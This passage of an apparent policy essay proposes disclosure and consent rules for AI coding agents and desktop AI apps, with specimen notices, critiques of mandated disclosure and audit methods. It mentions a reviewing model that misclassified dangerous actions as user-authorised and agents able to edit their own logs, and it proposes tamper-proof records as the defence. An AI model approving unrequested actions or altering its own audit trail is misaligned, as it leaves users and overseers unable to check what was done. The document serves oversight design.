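| Installing the tool | Changes outside its own folder; data it sends, and to whom | Complete list of changes for that version | Usage metrics; programs that start at login, unless the tool needs them |
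| Changing another program | Which program, what access this gives, how to undo it | Location and contents of the change | The change itself |
| Updating the tool | Wider access, new recipients of data, or a change in who approves actions | All other changes | The wider access |
| Routine work in the project | Nothing beyond normal progress | Every command and file change | Nothing |
| Unexpected or permanent actions | The effect, whether the user can undo it, and what nobody knows | The exact command and the steps that led to it | Install scripts nobody has approved; access to login keys |
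| Finishing a task | Changes outside the project and anything still running | The complete record | Nothing |

For most tools, the list shown during installation would take only a few lines. The maker would publish the complete list with each version as a machine-readable file. If a script or an agent runs the installer and nobody is there to answer questions, the optional parts should stay off. Claude-mem's installer skips its telemetry question in that situation, and under this rule it would also have to leave telemetry off.

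Changes to other programs need separate consent because someone who installs a chat app hasn't agreed to changes in their browser. The best time to ask is when the user first tries to use the feature, because the question won't make much sense to them before then. If they refuse, or later remove the connection, the tool should keep that choice after every restart and update.

Most updates would need no notice. Claude Code releases roughly thirty versions a month, and probably very few of them widen its access or send data to someone new. But users should have heard about the switch to auto mode before their first session in it, not at the start of that session. A maker could still install security fixes without delay and leave any new access off until the user answered. If only the telemetry's recipient changed, the tool could pause the telemetry.

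At the start of a task, the tool should show the user which folders the agent can change, which network addresses it can reach and which credentials it can read, and it should enforce those limits. The user doesn't need to approve work that stays within those limits and that they can undo. The tool should get the user's approval before the agent exceeds a limit or does something permanent, such as emailing a file or deleting data that has no backup.

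A second model can still handle most reviews, but Anthropic's reviewing model sometimes misclassified dangerous actions as authorised by the user. The tool should require the user's approval before taking a permanent action they didn't clearly request. It should also list afterwards what the model approved on their behalf.

The record is only useful as evidence if the agent can't edit it. An agent usually has the user's privileges, so it can change any log file that the user can. The harness could write the log through a separate account, or to a file that the operating system only lets programs add to. YoloFS's journal is a working example for file changes, though only on Linux. Storing the log on the maker's server would also protect it from the agent, but would create another transfer of data that needs consent.

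A detailed record is itself a privacy risk. The attacker who reached Cursor's marketplace found login credentials in recordings of agent sessions. A tool should therefore log file names, commands and network addresses, remove any passwords it recognises, and leave out file contents. Users should be able to delete the record, but deletion should require a step the agent can't perform, such as entering a password.

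### Two specimen disclosures

The first specimen is for a desktop app that wants to use the browser. Acme is an invented company.

> **Let Acme Assistant use Chrome?**
>
> It can read pages and act for you on any site where you're logged in, including email and banking. It sends what it reads to Acme.
>
> This adds one file to Chrome's folder and changes no other browser. Disconnecting in Settings removes the file but can't undo messages or purchases.
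>
> [Not now] [Connect Chrome]

The app would show this notice when the user first asked for something that required a browser. The notice mentions the access before the file because users have much more reason to care about their bank account than about a manifest. "Native messaging host" would mean nothing to most people, so the term belongs on a details page. The notice mentions email and banking because users can easily accept "any site where you're logged in" without thinking of a particular site.

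The notice names the company that receives the data and distinguishes between removing the connection and undoing what happened through it. "Not now" has the same prominence as "Connect Chrome". If the user chooses "Not now", the app should wait until they next request a browser task before asking again.

The second specimen is for an agent that needs a package to open spreadsheets. Both package names are invented.

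> **Install sheet-reader to open your spreadsheets?**
>
> It comes with 14 other packages from npm, all kept in this project's folder.
>
> One of them, fast-unzip, includes code that runs during installation. We haven't checked it. It could read your files, including login keys, and send them to someone. Uninstalling wouldn't undo that.
>
> [See all 15] [Cancel] [Install without running it] [Install and run it]

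The heading gives the purpose, the part of the request that someone who can't program can judge. The notice gives the number of packages but names only the one with an install script, and a separate screen lists the rest. npm can already supply the number from a dry run and identify the package with the script from its list of scripts awaiting approval. The notice includes "We haven't checked it" so that users don't take the tool's silence as approval.

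"Install without running it" lets the user continue the task without trusting the script. Some packages won't work without their scripts, and the agent could then make a more specific request.

The warning about login keys is true of almost any install script that runs with the user's privileges, yet most such scripts are harmless, so people who saw it every day would soon ignore it. The tool should therefore show the warning only when a package has a script that nobody has approved, and install other packages without a prompt if the user's request covers them. If the tool could run the script in a sandbox without access to login keys or the network, it could drop the warning.

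Neither example has been tested. Before a standard adopts wording like this, researchers would need to show it to people, including some who can't program, and ask them what would change on their computer if they agreed.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". They reviewed studies of loans, medical consent and contracts, where laws require one party, such as a lender or a doctor, to give another standard information before a decision. They accept that people face complicated choices they know little about, and don't deny that information can help.

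They say this is because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers have to identify the information that matters, companies have to assemble and present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. People often don't want to make the decision at all. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of their later book, repeats their example of Judge Posner, who said of his home loan documents, "I didn't read, I just signed".

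Simpler notices don't satisfy them either. A loan's annual percentage rate condenses its cost into one number, but a borrower can't tell from that number whether to prefer a lower rate or lower monthly payments. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted clearer risk levels, but a coding tool that labelled each action "low", "medium" or "high" risk would have a similar problem, because users couldn't tell from the label whether they would mind a particular change.

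Ben-Shahar and Schneider also expect disclosures to multiply, because lawmakers see each new one as harmless. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), which says that disclosure "cannot be fixed", counts 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing. Each additional document takes attention away from the others. The greatest harm may be that lawmakers require a notice and then see no need for a more effective rule.

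The evidence on coding agents mostly supports their view of how people behave. Only about half of surveyed developers say they read permission requests carefully, and testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. A norm that depends on every user reading and weighing every notice would almost certainly fail.

Bubb accepts much of this criticism but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. He would test which disclosures work and keep those. He also points out that a notice can influence people's intuitive reactions without teaching them anything. For example, a red border around a request to delete files might make someone stop and look. That could well prevent harm, but if the person still didn't understand the request, their agreement wouldn't be informed consent.

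Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, replies in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that disclosure can work through markets and companies' internal reviews, even when most people ignore it. His examples include fuel economy estimates for cars and the Energy Star label for efficient products. A company that has to publish a figure may first try to improve it. This argument suits software particularly well.

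The manifests show how this might work for coding tools. If Anthropic had been required to publish a list of the browsers Claude Desktop registered with, someone at the company might have noticed that most of them were unsupported. That is speculation, but one expert reader can clearly inform many other people. Hanff found a single unfamiliar file by accident, and within days his post about it had more than 150,000 views, by his own count in a later post on That Privacy Guy. A published list would have let experts like him learn about the registrations without that accident.

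The complete list is thus mainly for researchers, employers and regulators, and it can be useful to them even if ordinary users never open it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies more to the on-screen notices. To curb the growth they predict, a standard could cap the number of notices a tool may show during installation, so that adding one would mean removing or merging another.

### Would more disclosure cause more fatigue?

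A disclosure norm would overload users if it simply added notices to current prompts. Salerno and colleagues found that 42.1% of developers sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. But the proposed norm would also remove prompts for routine work that the user can undo, and these make up a large share of the prompts in tools that ask about every edit. A maker could report the average number of prompts per session before and after the change to show whether the norm was working as intended.

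However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, setting rules in advance reduced the number of prompts, but participants had explicitly approved about 90% of the unrequested actions that still went ahead. When a tool can tell that the user didn't ask for an action, it should therefore state this in the notice. Yan's prompts didn't include this information.

### Would safe defaults work better than notices?

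Limits on what coding tools can do would often protect users better than disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to consider which problems need substantive regulation instead. For coding tools, that could mean requiring a sandbox, blocking install scripts and keeping agents away from login keys. These measures protect even people who never read disclosures. If a maker could choose only one improvement for users who can't program, a safe default would probably help more than a better prompt.

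The norm therefore protects users by keeping several capabilities off by default. But defaults can't replace disclosure, because useful work sometimes requires an exception. An agent can't book a flight without access to a browser, and someone has to decide whether to allow that. Users also need to know what the default is, because one person who starts with an agent's recommended settings may get a sandbox while another gets a model that approves commands.

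### Can a tool describe effects that it can't predict?

A disclosure can't fully describe what a package's script will do, but it can state the enforced limits on what the script can reach. Telling the user "This code can't read files outside the project" is more useful than guessing which files it will open.

A model's own description is much less dependable. When Yan's classifier sorted ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels across runs, though it labeled ten clear tools the same way every time. So a harness could let a model describe a known effect in plain words, but it should identify the effect from an enforced limit, a package manager's report or the recorded changes.

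If the tool can't enforce a limit, it should warn the user that it can't predict what a command will do. A maker could abuse this by attaching the same vague warning to every command, so the norm should require each warning to name the specific code or access that the tool can't assess.

### Don't experienced users choose autonomy knowingly?

Some users clearly don't want to supervise everything a coding tool does. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted to decide exactly what an agent can access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". An expert working in a disposable virtual machine has little reason to read warnings about its files. The norm should let such users turn off whole types of prompt after one clear explanation of what they are giving up.

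Experience is still a poor reason to assume consent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Developers seem to apply their own level of comfort to most of their work, whatever the stakes. Experienced users don't all want fewer prompts, either. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refuse blanket permissions and prefer to be asked each time.

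An expert's choice should also apply only to that expert. If a shared project contains one developer's approval of an install script, the tool should still ask each of that developer's colleagues. The tool should keep the record even when prompts are off, because someone who doesn't watch an agent work has more need to check afterwards.

### What would it cost small projects?

A volunteer who maintains a small tool can't run user studies or build a tamper-resistant log. A rule that required both could lead volunteers to stop publishing their tools, while large companies would hire someone to comply. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right to count such burdens, which lawmakers easily overlook.

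The harness and the package manager could handle most of the disclosure. Every project that an agent installs passes through them, so one good implementation could serve thousands of small projects. A package that only adds files to the user's project and runs no install script would need no disclosure of its own. A small project that changes the user's browser or starts a program at login should still have to disclose this, which takes one sentence in the installer, because the effect on the user is the same whoever wrote the code.

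Companies that make widely used harnesses should have to provide the protected record. Small open-source harnesses could start with an ordinary log and a clear statement that the agent can edit it.

### Who would check, and how?

An outsider can check an installer by comparing a computer before and after installation. Microsoft's free Attack Surface Analyzer already does this. Microsoft pointed out in *Announcing new Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0* (2019) that people rarely know what an installation changes on their computers.

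Microsoft's Attack Surface Analyzer takes snapshots of a system before and after a tester installs software, then lists the differences. According to the project's documentation, it covers changes to the system including files, user accounts, background services, network ports, certificates and firewall settings. It works on Windows, Linux and macOS. Microsoft recommends using a clean system with little other software, and full use requires administrator rights.

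Makers could run the same comparison before each release and generate much of their published list from it. Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0* (2024) reports that the company's own product groups already use the tool to catalogue the changes their installers make.

A test of an app like Claude Desktop would go through these steps:

1. Start with a clean machine that has two browsers, and take a snapshot.
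2. Install the app, open it, refuse every optional feature, and take another snapshot.
3. Compare the differences with the maker's published list.
4. Delete one of the app's additions, restart the app, and see whether it comes back.
5. Install the next update and compare again.
6. Uninstall the app and record what remains.

Hanff had to work out much of this from timestamps and logs, because he had no snapshot from before the installation. The fourth step would also have settled whether Claude Desktop restores a deleted manifest at every launch.

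Snapshots show that a file changed, but not that a program read a login key and sent it away. To detect that, a tester would need to monitor file access and network traffic during the run. Makers can also switch features on remotely for only some users, so testers should repeat the comparison on different accounts and dates.

To check the task layer, testers could give each agent a set of small projects with hidden side effects, like the 11 built for YoloFS, and compare the agent's record with what actually changed. They could also tell the agent to alter the record, to see whether the protection against tampering works.

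Automatic review is the hardest part to check from outside. Michael and Roesner could observe when Claude approved an action without asking, but they note that outsiders can't know exactly how closed-source agents handle permissions. Makers would have to give auditors access to the reviewing model's instructions and a sample of its decisions.

No single body is well placed to do all of this. Marketplaces for editor extensions could require a published list before they accept a tool, and refuse tools whose lists turn out to be wrong. Certification companies such as AppEsteem could run the installation tests for a fee, and large employers could buy only tools that pass. Regulators could then concentrate on serious complaints. Published lists would help them, because a false statement about what a tool installs is easier to prove than an omission.
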